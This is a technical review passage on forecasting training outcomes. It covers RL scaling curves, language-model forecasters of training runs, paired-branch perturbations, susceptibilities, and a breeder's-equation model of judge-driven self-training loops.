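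Longer answers moved the midpoint from 2,542 to 11,272 GPU-hours. At 8,000 GPU-hours, the standard run had made 90 per cent of its eventual gain, while the run with longer answers had made only 34 per cent. A developer who stopped both runs at that point would see the standard run ahead. They would also be fitting the slower run's curve to data from before its midpoint, which contain little information about its higher ceiling.

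A developer also cannot predict the ceiling of a new recipe by adding up the effects of its parts. When Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, and then removed the precision fix, the 8-billion-weight model reached about the same ceiling, but the fix still helped on Llama-4 Scout. A fitted ceiling therefore describes one model trained with one recipe. If the developer changes the recipe halfway through a run, the old ceiling no longer applies.

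### Runs that leave the curve

Some recipes became unstable before they got near the ceiling a fit would predict. Khatri and colleagues' baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. Training lasted until about 5,000 GPU-hours with better settings for DAPO, 6,000 with the precision fix, and 7,000 with CISPO, a different loss function. Runs with another loss function, GSPO, sometimes diverged suddenly mid-training. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint worked for the 8-billion-weight model, but Llama-4 Scout became unstable again despite repeated restarts.

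The instability often came with truncation, where an answer reaches the length limit before the model finishes it. When 10 to 15 per cent of answers were truncated, performance typically fell and did not recover without intervention. In the ScaleRL runs on the smaller model, truncation stayed below 5 per cent for over 90 per cent of training. Khatri and colleagues recommend watching the truncation rate as a warning sign. It is useful because truncation can rise while the pass rate still follows the sigmoid.

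The forecasts closely matched the outcomes for the recipes that stayed stable. Testing the curve on those recipes is reasonable, but a developer partway through a new run does not yet know whether the recipe will stay stable. The sigmoid has no parameter for collapse, so even a perfect fit cannot be used to estimate the probability of collapse.

### A power law with no ceiling

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reached a different formula. They trained 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. For a model with $N$ weights, they modelled the error rate $L$, which is 1 minus the pass rate, as

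$$\log L(N, X) = -k(N)\,\log X + E(N),\qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

where $X$ is either compute or the amount of training data. The coefficient $k$ measures how efficiently the model learns, and $E$ sets the height of the line. If $k$ is 0.1, ten times the compute multiplies the error rate by 0.79. The efficiency levels off as models grow, with diminishing gains above 32 billion weights. The error rate itself does not level off, so the formula implies a ceiling of 100 per cent for every model.

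Tan and colleagues made two kinds of forecast. In the first, they fitted the formula to the early steps of a run and predicted the rest. In the second, they fitted it to models of up to 32 billion weights and predicted how efficiently the 72-billion-weight model would learn. They report close agreement and an $R^2$ above 0.99 for both. The formula fitted Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion weights equally well.

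The two equations give only part of the forecast for the largest model. They include a rule for how $k$ depends on size but none for $E$, so they determine only the slope of the new model's line. Its height has to come from measurements of the large model or from a further assumption.

A simple calculation suggests that a law with no ceiling and a sigmoid with a ceiling of 0.645 both fit so well because they are nearly identical around the sigmoid's midpoint. If the sigmoid from the longest run by Khatri and colleagues is assumed to start at 0.30, a straight line fitted on logarithmic axes to its error rates at half the midpoint, the midpoint and twice the midpoint has an $R^2$ of 0.997. At ten times the midpoint, though, the line predicts a pass rate of 0.71 and the sigmoid predicts 0.64. At a hundred times the midpoint, they predict 0.84 and 0.645.

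A fit can therefore have an $R^2$ above 0.99 even if the record has not reached the ceiling. Tan and colleagues describe the nearly constant efficiency as a feature of the rapid rise in performance, so their law may predict the rest of that rise well but the ceiling poorly.

Two details of the training also limit where the law can be applied. The researchers sorted the problems from easy to hard, so the straight line may not hold for other orderings or other models. They also tested repeating problems, as a developer with few of them must. With the total amount of training held fixed, using each problem up to 25 times made no significant difference to the final error rate, but using each one 100 times led to overfitting. A record from the first few passes would not show this overfitting.

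The law also describes only the kind of problem the models trained on. Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved results on other mathematics tests, barely changed results on coding and science tests, and made the larger models worse at logic puzzles.

### Can language models forecast better than curves?

An experienced researcher judging a training run considers its learning rate, its algorithm and how similar runs turned out, as well as its scores. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested whether language models can use this kind of knowledge. They collected 682 real training runs, showed each forecaster the first 20 per cent of a run and asked it to predict the score at eight later points. The language models also received the run's settings, a description and excerpts from its code.

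Zhao and colleagues compared every forecast with the guess that the value would stay at its last observed level. A skill of 0 means the forecast is no better than this guess, 1 means it is perfect, and a negative skill means it is worse than the guess. A skill of 0.4 means the forecast's typical error is 40 per cent smaller than the guess's.

| Forecaster | Pretraining and fine-tuning losses | Reinforcement-learning runs |
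|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| LC-PFN | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Power law | 0.44 | 0.04 |

LC-PFN is a neural network trained on synthetic learning curves, much like the one Lee, Lee and colleagues built. The best language models did about as well as LC-PFN on losses, and the only clear difference was GPT-5.6 Sol's lead of 0.10 on fine-tuning runs. The advantage was much larger on reinforcement learning, where Claude Opus 5 led LC-PFN by 0.29 on the questions both answered (95 per cent interval 0.18 to 0.41).

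Zhao and colleagues did not include the sigmoid among their curves, so their results do not show that language models beat it. The closest curve they tested, a saturating exponential, had a skill of 0.14 on the reinforcement-learning runs. Those runs came from more than 20 public projects with different algorithms and very noisy rewards, whereas Khatri and colleagues forecast averages over thousands of answers from recipes they had chosen for their stability. The low skill of the curves suggests that the success of the ScaleRL forecasts may not carry over to ordinary training logs.

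Gemini 3.1 Pro matched GPT-5.6 Sol on fine-tuning but had a skill of −0.15 on reinforcement learning, meaning its forecasts were worse than repeating the last value. It tended to predict that rewards would keep rising, and about half of its forecasts went outside the range of values the run ever reached.

Only part of the advantage came from reading about the experiment. Claude Opus 5 had a skill of 0.33 on reinforcement learning when it saw only the curve, and 0.43 when it also saw the settings, description and code. The extra information made no measurable difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's skill.

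Which method was more accurate also depended on the length of the record. When Zhao and colleagues showed LC-PFN half of each run instead of a fifth, its error on 90 reinforcement-learning questions fell from 83 to 59 per cent of the simple guess's error. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at about 68 per cent, so LC-PFN was more accurate with the longer record. Leaving out the earliest part of the record, as Khatri and colleagues advise, reduced the error of an average of several fitted curves from 137 to 80 per cent of the simple guess's error.

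The developer in the running example has seen only 5 per cent of the run. On a separate set of 100 questions, LC-PFN's forecasts from 5 per cent of a run had more than twice the error of forecasts that simply repeated the value at 20 per cent.

Information from earlier runs helped more than anything else. When Zhao and colleagues added the complete curves of three related runs to the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol's error on loss curves fell by 39 per cent. A curve-forecasting network also benefited from the same three runs, reaching a skill of 0.82, compared with 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The extra information came from runs that had gone further, as it does with a good prior.

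Unlike a fitted curve, a language model can take account of a change the developer has planned but not yet made. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models, half of which had a code change that froze some of the weights from step 150 onwards. The record ended before that step, so the early curves contained no sign of the change. Given a description of each run, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. Picking whichever run was ahead at the time was right in 46 per cent of pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, and the measured increase was 0.116.

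Unplanned failures were much harder to predict. Zhao and colleagues tested whether forecasters could tell 100 runs that later failed from 200 similar healthy ones. When the failure was 2 per cent of the planned training away, the best language models ranked a failing run as more likely to fail than a healthy one about three times in four. At 10 per cent, they did so only 61 to 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. LC-PFN did no better than chance at either distance.

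## Measuring the response by perturbing training

All the forecasts so far start from a record of an undisturbed training run. Such a record shows how the model changed under the optimisation it received, but it can't separate one cause from another. For example, if accuracy gains slow down while the learning rate falls on a schedule, the log looks the same whether the lower learning rate caused the slowdown or the model ran out of easy problems.

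A developer can separate the two by perturbing the run. They load the same checkpoint twice, change one setting in one copy, and train both copies on the same data. The difference between the copies after a given number of steps is the response to that change, from that checkpoint, over that many steps.

Training both branches on the same data removes much of the noise from the difference between them. Suppose the random choice of batches gives each branch an error with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the two errors have correlation $r$, the difference has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}$, which is $1.41\sigma$ for independent branches and $0.32\sigma$ at a correlation of 0.95. Sharing data works less well in RLVR because the model writes the answers it trains on. Even if the developer gives both branches the same problems and random seeds, their training data diverge as soon as the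 models do.

### A pulse of extra weight decay

*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) used paired branches to test how reproducible a response is. The network was a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 97 (the remainder after dividing the sum by 97). Researchers often use this task to study grokking, a late jump from memorising examples to solving new ones.

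The push acted on weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Truong tripled the decay for 200 steps, then restored it and continued training. The learning rate was 0.001, and the normal decay coefficient was 0.5 in half of the runs and 1.0 in the other half. The push was not tiny, since the extra decay alone would shrink the weights by 18 per cent at the lower coefficient and 33 per cent at the higher one if nothing opposed it.

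The main experiment used 114 checkpoints from 20 fresh runs, all taken before the network first reached 95 per cent accuracy on test problems. Truong selected them using a rule fixed in advance, based on the overall size of the weights and the training loss, without considering how they responded to the pulse. He continued each checkpoint in three pairs of branches, one with the pulse and one without, and both branches in a pair used the same batches. Repeating a control branch on three of the checkpoints gave exactly the same weights every time, so hardware noise could not be mistaken for a response.

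The response was the difference between the branches in the base-10 logarithm of test loss. Using accuracy instead would usually have given a difference of zero, because at 500 steps accuracy was below 1 per cent for 61 per cent of checkpoints and above 99 per cent for another 14 per cent.

### Reproducibility falls with the horizon

The same pulse can produce different responses because the checkpoints differ, or because the batches after the checkpoint differ. Truong compared these two sources of variation with the ratio

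$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{checkpoint}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{checkpoint}}+\sigma^2_{\text{continuation}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{checkpoint}}$ is the variance of the response between checkpoints, after removing stable differences between runs and between regions of weight size and loss. The term $\sigma^2_{\text{continuation}}$ is the variance between repeated continuations of one checkpoint. A ratio of 1 means that repeated continuations of a checkpoint all give the same response, and a ratio of 0 means that checkpoints differ only by chance.

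At 500 steps the ratio was 0.934, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.894 to 0.967. The variance was 0.1334 between checkpoints and 0.00945 between continuations. One standard deviation therefore corresponds to a factor of 2.3 in test loss between checkpoints and 1.25 between continuations, so a single pair of branches is enough to tell most checkpoints apart.

The ratio fell to 0.594 at 1,000 steps and 0.531 at 2,000. The variance between checkpoints grew over this range, but the variance between continuations grew much faster. The reported ratios imply that the latter was more than 12 times as large at 2,000 steps as at 500. One possible reason is that different batches shift the step at which the network starts to generalise, so the measured response depends on where that step falls.

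More repeats can recover the signal, but the developer would need to average about 13 pairs of branches per checkpoint at 2,000 steps to match the precision of one pair at 500 steps.

The ratio also depends on the choice of checkpoints. If the checkpoints had differed half as much, with the same noise, it would have been 0.78 at 500 steps instead of 0.934. A high ratio at 500 steps shows that the response at 500 steps is repeatable, but not that it predicts the response at 2,000.

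### Matching checkpoints from different runs

Measuring responses takes extra training, so it would help if a developer could instead find a similar checkpoint from an earlier run and assume that the current one responds in the same way.

Truong tested this with 15 descriptors of each checkpoint's weights, internal representations and gradients. Within a run, the descriptors contained some information about the response that weight size and loss did not. On seeds left out of the fit, predictions from the descriptors correlated with the actual deviations in response at 0.33 to 0.46.

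Matching checkpoints across runs was a harder test. Adding the descriptors to weight size, losses and related measures reduced the gap in response between matched checkpoints by 16.1 per cent. Truong then separated out the part of each descriptor that weight size and loss could predict, and shuffled the remainders between runs. The shuffled descriptors should have added no new information about the response, but they still reduced the gap by a median of 12.9 per cent, and 30 per cent of the shuffles did at least as well as the real descriptors. Most of the apparent benefit seems to come from giving the matching model more ways to use weight size and loss.

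This test could still have missed a weak signal. When Truong added an artificial signal to the descriptors, the test detected it reliably only when it was about eight times as strong as the real one. The matching analysis also used a pooled dataset that had helped shape the method, and it used only the response at 500 steps. The study covers one small network, one task and one kind of push, so it is a good demonstration of how to measure a response but weak evidence about how large models respond.

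### Inferring the response from fluctuations

A developer may be able to learn how a system responds without pushing it at all. Take a single weight $w$ that a force $-kw$ pulls back towards zero while random noise of strength $T$ jostles it. Left alone, it wanders around zero with variance $T/k$. A constant push $F$ moves its average to

$$\frac{F}{k} = \frac{\text{variance}}{T}\,F$$

so the size of the wandering determines the response. A weight that wanders widely has only a weak force holding it, and moves a long way when pushed.

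The fluctuation-dissipation theorem extends this to responses over time. Let $C(\tau)$ be the covariance between the weight's values at two moments $\tau$ apart, and $R(\tau)$ the part of a brief unit kick that remains after a time $\tau$. In equilibrium,

$$R(\tau) = -\frac{1}{T}\,\frac{dC(\tau)}{d\tau}$$

For the single weight, $C(\tau) = (T/k)\,e^{-k\tau}$, which gives $R(\tau) = e^{-k\tau}$. The kick fades at the same rate as a spontaneous fluctuation.

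*Fluctuation-learning relationship in neural networks* (Kurikawa and Kaneko, 2024) derives a similar relation for simulated networks of neurons with brain-like learning rules. The speed of learning a target was proportional to the variance of the network's activity along the target's direction before learning, multiplied by the squared response to the input. The derivation assumes small changes in the connections, but in simulations the relation also estimated the time to complete learning, by which point the connections had changed a lot. The small-push assumption may therefore be less strict than it looks. However, the simulated neurons settled much faster than the connections changed, so the activity stayed close to equilibrium.

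### Susceptibilities

For a trained network, the fluctuations can come from a Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over weights that favours those with low loss. Suppose the developer wants to know how a property $f(w)$ would respond to a change in the training data. Mixing a fraction $h$ of new data into the old changes the loss from $L$ to $L + h\,\Delta L$, where $\Delta L$ is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old. The posterior around a checkpoint $w^*$ is

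$$p_h(w) = \frac{1}{Z_h}\exp\!\left(-n\beta\,\big[L(w)+h\,\Delta L(w)\big]-\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|w-w^*\|^2\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples and $Z_h$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly low loss counts, and $\gamma$ keeps the weights near the checkpoint. Differentiating the logarithm gives

$$\frac{\partial \log p_h}{\partial h} = -n\beta\,\big(\Delta L-\langle\Delta L\rangle\big)$$

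where angle brackets denote an average over the posterior. The average of $f$ therefore changes at the rate $-n\beta\,\langle f\,(\Delta L-\langle\Delta L\rangle)\rangle$. The susceptibility is this rate at $h=0$ divided by $n\beta$:

$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial\langle f\rangle}{\partial h}\bigg|_{h=0} = -\mathrm{Cov}(f,\Delta L)$$

If the weight settings that do well on the new data also tend to have a high $f$, then adding that data raises $f$.

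The formula is accurate for small pushes but can fail for large ones. Suppose the posterior contains three equally likely weight settings, with $\Delta L$ equal to −1, 0 and 1 and $f$ equal to 4, 3 and 2. The average of $f$ is 3 and the susceptibility is 2/3. For a push of $n\beta h = 0.1$, the formula predicts an average of 3.07, which is right to two decimal places. For a push of 3, it predicts 5.00, which is impossible because no setting has an $f$ above 4. The true average is 3.95.

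Nobody can calculate such a posterior exactly for a large model, so researchers draw samples from it. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics does this by adding noise to gradient descent:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big[n\beta\,\nabla L_m(w_t)+\gamma\,(w_t-w^*)\Big]+\sqrt{\epsilon}\;\eta_t$$

where $L_m$ is the loss on a small batch, $\epsilon$ is the step size and $\eta_t$ is standard Gaussian noise. The developer records $f$ and the loss on each training example at many points along this path, then computes the covariances. One set of samples gives the susceptibility to every training example at once, whereas pushing would take a separate branch for each.

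Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, tested a prediction of this kind by retraining. They trained a transformer with 15 million weights to generate grids in which occupied squares form a connected path from bottom to top. The part of the susceptibility related to these paths suggested that sparser grids would make the paths easier to learn. Models retrained on more of the sparser grids learned faster, and models retrained on more of the denser ones learned more slowly. The prediction gave the direction of the effect but not its size.

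### Using susceptibilities to debias a reward model

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a much larger model in *Patterning in Practice*. A reward model scores answers, and developers use its scores to train other models. It learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. The longer answer is often the one marked as better, so reward models tend to favour length and elaborate formatting for their own sake.

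The researchers sampled around a reward model with 9 billion weights and estimated how each of 74,508 training pairs affected its loss on three parts of a benchmark. In the Easy part the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in the Normal part the styles match, and in the Hard part the wrong answer is more elaborate. They chose a target change $d\mu$ that raised the Easy loss and lowered the other two, and gave each training pair $j$ the weight

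$$\rho_j = 1+\alpha\,\big(\hat\chi^{+}d\mu\big)_j$$

The matrix $\hat\chi$ contains the estimated susceptibilities. Its pseudo-inverse, $\hat\chi^{+}$, converts a desired change in the losses into a change in the data, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of that change. They then retrained the model on the reweighted pairs.

Accuracy on the Hard part rose from 42.4 to 56.6 per cent, averaged over five seeds. Easy accuracy fell from 87.6 to 73.6, and the overall score hardly changed. The target also included a lower Normal loss, but accuracy on the Normal part fell by 1.5 points. On a separate benchmark, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

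One severe side effect was a drop in accuracy, from 96.3 to 52.2 per cent, on Easy questions that sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The researchers traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the worse answer was a short refusal. Resetting the weights on those pairs to 1 reduced the drop from 44.1 to 13.3 points. The three measured losses had combined these questions with many others, so the target did not limit this drop separately.

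The weights computed on this model also raised Hard accuracy on other models, by 16.0 points on a smaller model of the same family and 13.6 on a larger one, but by only 2.8 on a model from another family. A measured response can therefore carry over between related models, at least when the training data and procedure stay the same.

These results support using susceptibilities to predict the direction of a change, but not its size. Wang, Donoway and Murfet calculate that the changes in loss they targeted were about as large as the losses themselves, far outside the range where a linear response is guaranteed. For the roughly 5 per cent of pairs with negative weights, they swapped the better and worse answers. They also tuned the target and its strength on the two benchmarks. Sampling alone took about 2,000 GPU-hours, so the method doesn't necessarily use less compute than a few paired branches.

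### What equilibrium means for a training run

The susceptibility formula contains no time. It compares the average before a small change in the data with the average after the system has settled again. If the loss is roughly quadratic near the checkpoint, with a matrix $H$ of second derivatives, the formula becomes

$$\frac{\partial\langle f\rangle}{\partial h} \approx -\nabla f^{\top}\Big(H+\frac{\gamma}{n\beta}I\Big)^{-1}\nabla\Delta L$$

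When $\gamma = 0$, this is how far $f$ moves by the time the weights reach their new minimum. The first-order expansion for a training step instead gives how fast $f$ initially moves.

In the reward-model study, $\gamma/n\beta$ was about 167. In any direction where the loss has much less curvature than that, the sampler's constraint determines how far the weights can move. The estimate then depends on a setting the researchers chose, so it doesn't show where real training would end up.

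A run at step 50 of 1,000 is also far from equilibrium. Sampling creates an artificial equilibrium around the checkpoint, while the parameters in the real run keep changing. Wang, Donoway and Murfet acknowledge that even the link between their samples and the intended posterior is not well understood theoretically.

### Pushes that never fade

More training doesn't always bring a network to equilibrium. Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, analysed linear regression trained by stochastic gradient descent without weight decay. The outcome depends on $\nu$, the number of weights divided by the number of training examples.

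When $\nu$ is below 1, the fluctuation-dissipation theorem holds and a brief kick to the weights fades away. A constant push then produces a finite total response. If every step uses all the examples, a unit push moves the average weight by 1 at $\nu = 0.5$ and by 9 at $\nu = 0.9$. Above 1, the theorem fails. A share of the kick remains for ever:

$$R(\infty) = \frac{\nu-1}{\nu}$$

With twice as many weights as examples, half of the kick never fades, so a constant push keeps moving the weights at a steady rate and the total response grows without limit.

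This happens because, with $d$ weights and $N$ examples, the weights can change in $d-N$ independent directions without affecting any prediction on the training data. These make up a share $(\nu-1)/\nu$ of all directions. No gradient acts along them, so training doesn't undo a push. Batch noise doesn't act along them either, so the weights never fluctuate there. A developer who relied on the fluctuations of ordinary training would wrongly conclude that the weights can't respond in these directions, when a push along them has a permanent effect.

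Li and Goldenfeld confirmed their predictions for training and test error in simulations, but linear regression is far simpler than a language model. Weight decay also provides some restoring pull, even in directions with no gradient. If the optimiser applies decay in the usual way, a kick along such a direction fades with a time constant of one divided by the product of the learning rate and the decay coefficient. This is 1,000 or 2,000 steps in Truong's runs, but about 500 million steps with the settings of the 9-billion-weight reward model, which trained for fewer than 1,200. If that model has many such directions, kicks along them are effectively permanent.

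### From a pulse to sustained pressure

Developers usually care about pressure that stays on, such as a higher learning rate for the rest of the run, but a pulse is cheaper to test. In a linear system whose properties stay constant, the two have an exact relation. The response at time $t$ to a push $F(s)$ is

$$\Delta(t) = \int_0^t R(t-s)\,F(s)\,ds$$

so a sustained push is equivalent to a series of pulses, and their responses add up. One reading of one pulse is still not enough. The table shows a push of 1 per step, first applied for 200 steps and read 500 steps after it began, then held on for 2,000 steps.

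| How a kick fades | 200-step pulse, read at 500 | Sustained push, read at 2,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time constant of 100 steps | 4.3 | 100 | 23 |
| Time constant of 500 steps | 90 | 491 | 5.4 |
| Never | 200 | 2,000 | 10 |

The sustained push delivers ten times the pulse's dose, but multiplying the pulse's effect by ten is correct only if the effect of each push never fades. To predict the response at 2,000 steps, the developer also has to track the pulse's effect for 2,000 steps. In Truong's experiment, nearly half of the remaining variation at 2,000 steps came from the continuation rather than the checkpoint.

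The condition that the system's properties stay constant is harder to meet. Truong's ratio was high at 500 steps because the same pulse had very different effects on different checkpoints, even after allowing for weight size, loss and stable differences between runs. A pulse at one checkpoint therefore can't substitute for pulses at later ones. The sustained push also changes the model, so its later stages act on a model that no pulse at the original checkpoint has tested.

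The developer could apply a separate pulse at each stage of the run, but covering 2,000 steps with ten pulses and following each one to the end takes 11,000 steps of extra training, compared with 2,000 for a single branch in which the push stays on. A brief pulse is a good way to measure how sensitive a checkpoint is over a short horizon. It is a reliable substitute for sustained pressure only if the response is proportional to the push and stays the same throughout the run, and checking this requires at least one branch with a sustained push.

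## Parameters that change during training

Truong's pulses of weight decay had different effects at different checkpoints, so the response to the same intervention can change during training. When it does, coefficients estimated from the first part of a run become inaccurate. How much this harms a forecast is easier to see in a process whose coefficients can be measured again in every round.

### The breeder's equation

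Plant and animal breeders choose some members of a population as parents and want to predict the average of the next generation. For this they use the breeder's equation,

$$R = h^2 S$$

The selection differential $S$ is the average trait value of the chosen parents minus the average of the whole population. The heritability $h^2$ is the share of the variation in the trait that parents reliably pass on. The response $R$ is the change in the population average from one generation to the next. If maize plants average 200 centimetres, the chosen parents average 220 and the heritability is 0.4, the next generation should average $200 + 0.4 \times 20 = 208$ centimetres.

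To forecast ten generations this way, the breeder has to assume that $h^2$ and $S$ stay constant, but selection can change both. If the chosen parents are all tall, for example, their offspring may vary less in height, and keeping the tallest fifth then gives a smaller $S$.

*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* puts learning algorithms in a similar form, $\Delta\theta = Mf + b + \xi$. The force $f$ is the slope of performance, the metric $M$ rescales the movement, $b$ covers momentum and similar effects, and $\xi$ is noise. Even without $b$ and $\xi$, the response stays constant only if $M$ and $f$ both stay constant or their changes cancel.

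### A judge that picks the training data

In a five-week project in 2026, a researcher fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, to tend either to take risky gambles or to write insecure code. The researcher then trained each model in rounds on a selection of its own answers. In each round, the model wrote six candidate answers to every prompt, and a judge compared each candidate with an alternative answer and kept the two candidates it preferred. The model trained on those, and the researcher measured the tendency again on separate prompts.

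For the gambling models, the measured value was the share of answers in which they chose the risky gamble. For the insecure-code models, it was a score from 0 to 1 for how insecure their answers were to three questions about their own coding habits.

Write $z$ for a candidate's score on this value and $q$ for the judge's preference score. If the two have a roughly linear relation, the expected value score of a candidate with preference $q$ is

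$$\mathbb{E}[z\mid q] = \bar z + \rho\,\sigma\,\frac{q-\bar q}{\sigma_q}$$

Here $\bar z$ and $\bar q$ are the averages over the six candidates, and $\sigma_q$ is the standard deviation of the judge's scores. The spread $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' value scores, and the agreement $\rho$ is the correlation between those scores and the judge's preferences. Averaging over the candidates that the judge keeps gives the selection differential:

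$$S = i\,\rho\,\sigma$$

The selection intensity $i$ is the number of standard deviations by which the kept candidates' mean preference score exceeds the average. Among six random draws from a normal distribution, the largest is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean and the second largest 0.64. Keeping two of six therefore gives an intensity of about 0.95, which is close enough to 1 that the researcher could leave out $i$ and simply multiply spread by agreement. This shortcut depends on how many candidates are kept, since keeping one of six would give 1.27 and keeping three would give 0.70.

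Suppose the candidates average 0.50, with a spread of 0.30 and an agreement of 0.6. The expected shift is $0.30 \times 0.6 = 0.18$, so the kept answers should average 0.68. The researcher also assumed that training moves the model all the way to that average (a heritability of 1), so the forecast for the next round is also 0.68. With a heritability of 0.5, it would be 0.59.

The data supported both steps reasonably well. Over 367 rounds, the product of spread and agreement accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in the difference between kept and average candidates. Over 340 rounds, using the average of the kept answers to predict the model's next value gave a mean error of 0.081, compared with 0.128 when assuming no change.

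### Freezing the first-round values

To forecast a whole run, the researcher measured the spread, the agreement and the make-up of the candidate pool in the first round only, then applied the rule repeatedly with those values fixed. The mean error in the final value was 0.118, compared with 0.431 when assuming no change. The error grew slowly with the horizon, from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead.

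This result supports the constant-parameter assumption, but the later rounds were a fairly easy test of it. The average distance from the starting value was 0.31 after one round and only 0.43 after four, so most of the movement came in the round in which the researcher had just measured the coefficients.

The ends of the scale also help correct forecasts. Repeating the step in the worked example with the spread and agreement held fixed gives 0.68, 0.86 and then 1.04, which is impossible because the average of real answers can't leave the scale. Letting the spread shrink as the answers become more alike delays the problem but doesn't remove it. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer with probability $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and if the spread shrinks in proportion to it, the forecasts are 0.68, 0.85, 0.98 and 1.03. The simplest remedy is to cap the forecast at 1.

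A cut-off at 0 and 1 makes a forecast look accurate whenever runs finish near those values, and many of these runs probably did. Their final values had a standard deviation of 0.370, compared with 0.29 for values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a maximum of 0.5 when half the runs finish at each end. If many runs did finish near the ends, a forecast that got only the direction right would have done quite well. Comparing the frozen rule with a guess that every run goes to whichever end the judge favours would be a harder test than comparing it with a forecast of no change.

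The researcher also built a version with noise, which produces a range of outcomes instead of a single number. It adds random error to the measurement of the value, the judge's choices and the effect of training. Bands meant to contain 80 per cent of the final values contained about 89 per cent, so they were slightly too wide. The simulated runs changed direction about as often as the real ones (1.22 times per run, compared with 1.20). The size of the noise was based on errors measured in these experiments, so the bands could be too narrow for a different kind of loop.

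### How identical set-ups can diverge

Most of the remaining forecast error came from changes in agreement. A judge can apply the same standard in every round and still agree with the value more in some rounds than in others, because agreement also depends on the candidates. For example, a judge that rewards clear explanations will favour risky answers if those are the model's clearest, but will stop favouring them once training has made the cautious answers equally clear.

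In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, this drift was enough to make some runs rise and others fall. A forecast that holds agreement at its first-round value can't predict that split.

A simple feedback rule shows how it can happen. Suppose the spread stays at 0.3 and the agreement is $\rho(x) = 2(x - 0.5)$, where $x$ is the current value, so the judge favours risk if the model already takes the gamble more than half the time. Each round then gives

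$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.6\,(x_t - 0.5)$$

The gap between two runs that start at 0.49 and 0.51 grows by a factor of 1.6 per round, reaching 0.13 after four rounds and 0.34 after six. If the developer assumed that each run's agreement stayed at its starting value, they would expect a gap of only 0.09 after six rounds. The starting agreements, −0.02 and 0.02, are also so close to zero that an estimate from a modest number of prompts could easily have the wrong sign.

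If $x$ shifts by $g(x)$ each round, a small error in the forecast of $x$ is multiplied by about $1 + g'(x)$ each round. Near the top of the scale, $g$ typically falls as $x$ rises, so early errors shrink, but they grow where $g$ rises with $x$. A small drift in a coefficient may therefore be harmless in one run and reverse the outcome of another.

The researcher also deliberately changed the coefficients. When the candidates had become nearly identical, adding answers from the original base model restored the spread, and the judge could again move a value that had been stuck. In another run, which had climbed close to the top of the scale, the researcher replaced the judge with a rule that always preferred the least risky answer. That set the agreement to −1, and the run reversed. Each result comes from a single experiment. The project has not been peer reviewed, and it covers short loops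 with two small models and simple training on selected answers, so the error figures may not carry over to large reinforcement-learning runs.

### A kernel that moves with the outputs

The linear-dynamics model has a similar weakness. It keeps the kernel at its starting value, but in a real network the kernel changes with the weights.

The smallest network with this property has two weights, $u$ and $v$, and the output $f = uv$. Train it to output 1 under squared loss. The gradient of $f$ is $(v, u)$, so the kernel is $K = u^2 + v^2$. If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, and $K = 2f$. The output then follows

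$$\frac{df}{dt} = K\,(1-f) = 2f(1-f)$$

Starting from $f = 0.05$, the kernel rises from 0.1 to 2 over the course of training.

| Time | Kernel | Output | Forecast with the starting kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 1.91 | 0.95 | 0.30 |

The real output reaches 0.95 at about time 2.9, but the fixed-kernel forecast does not get there until 29. The forecast error almost disappears when the weights are very unequal, which is a simple example of lazy training. If $u = 10$ and $v = 0.005$, the output also starts at 0.05, but the kernel changes by only about 0.02 per cent by the end of training.

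The starting point of the forecast also matters. Once the output of the equal-weights network has reached 0.9, the kernel is 1.8 and can rise only to 2, so a forecast from that checkpoint would have nearly the right rate. In this network the kernel changes fastest when the output does. If large networks behave similarly, early records would give poor estimates of their rates, because the weights usually change a lot at the start. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024) note in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* that gradients are usually large in the first steps of language-model pretraining, which implies substantial changes to the weights. Khatri and colleagues leave early training out of their fits, which is consistent with this.

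A developer with several checkpoints can measure the drift directly, by computing the kernel for the same examples at two of them and comparing the results:

$$\mathrm{similarity} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_1K_2)}{\|K_1\|\,\|K_2\|}$$

The similarity is 1 if the two kernels have the same proportions. It ignores their overall size, which affects the speed of learning, so the developer has to track that separately. In the two-weight network, the drift can be predicted exactly from the formula $K = 2f$. No such formula is available for a large language model. A high similarity between steps 25 and 50 would not show that the kernel will still be similar at step 1,000.

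### Learning rates that follow a schedule

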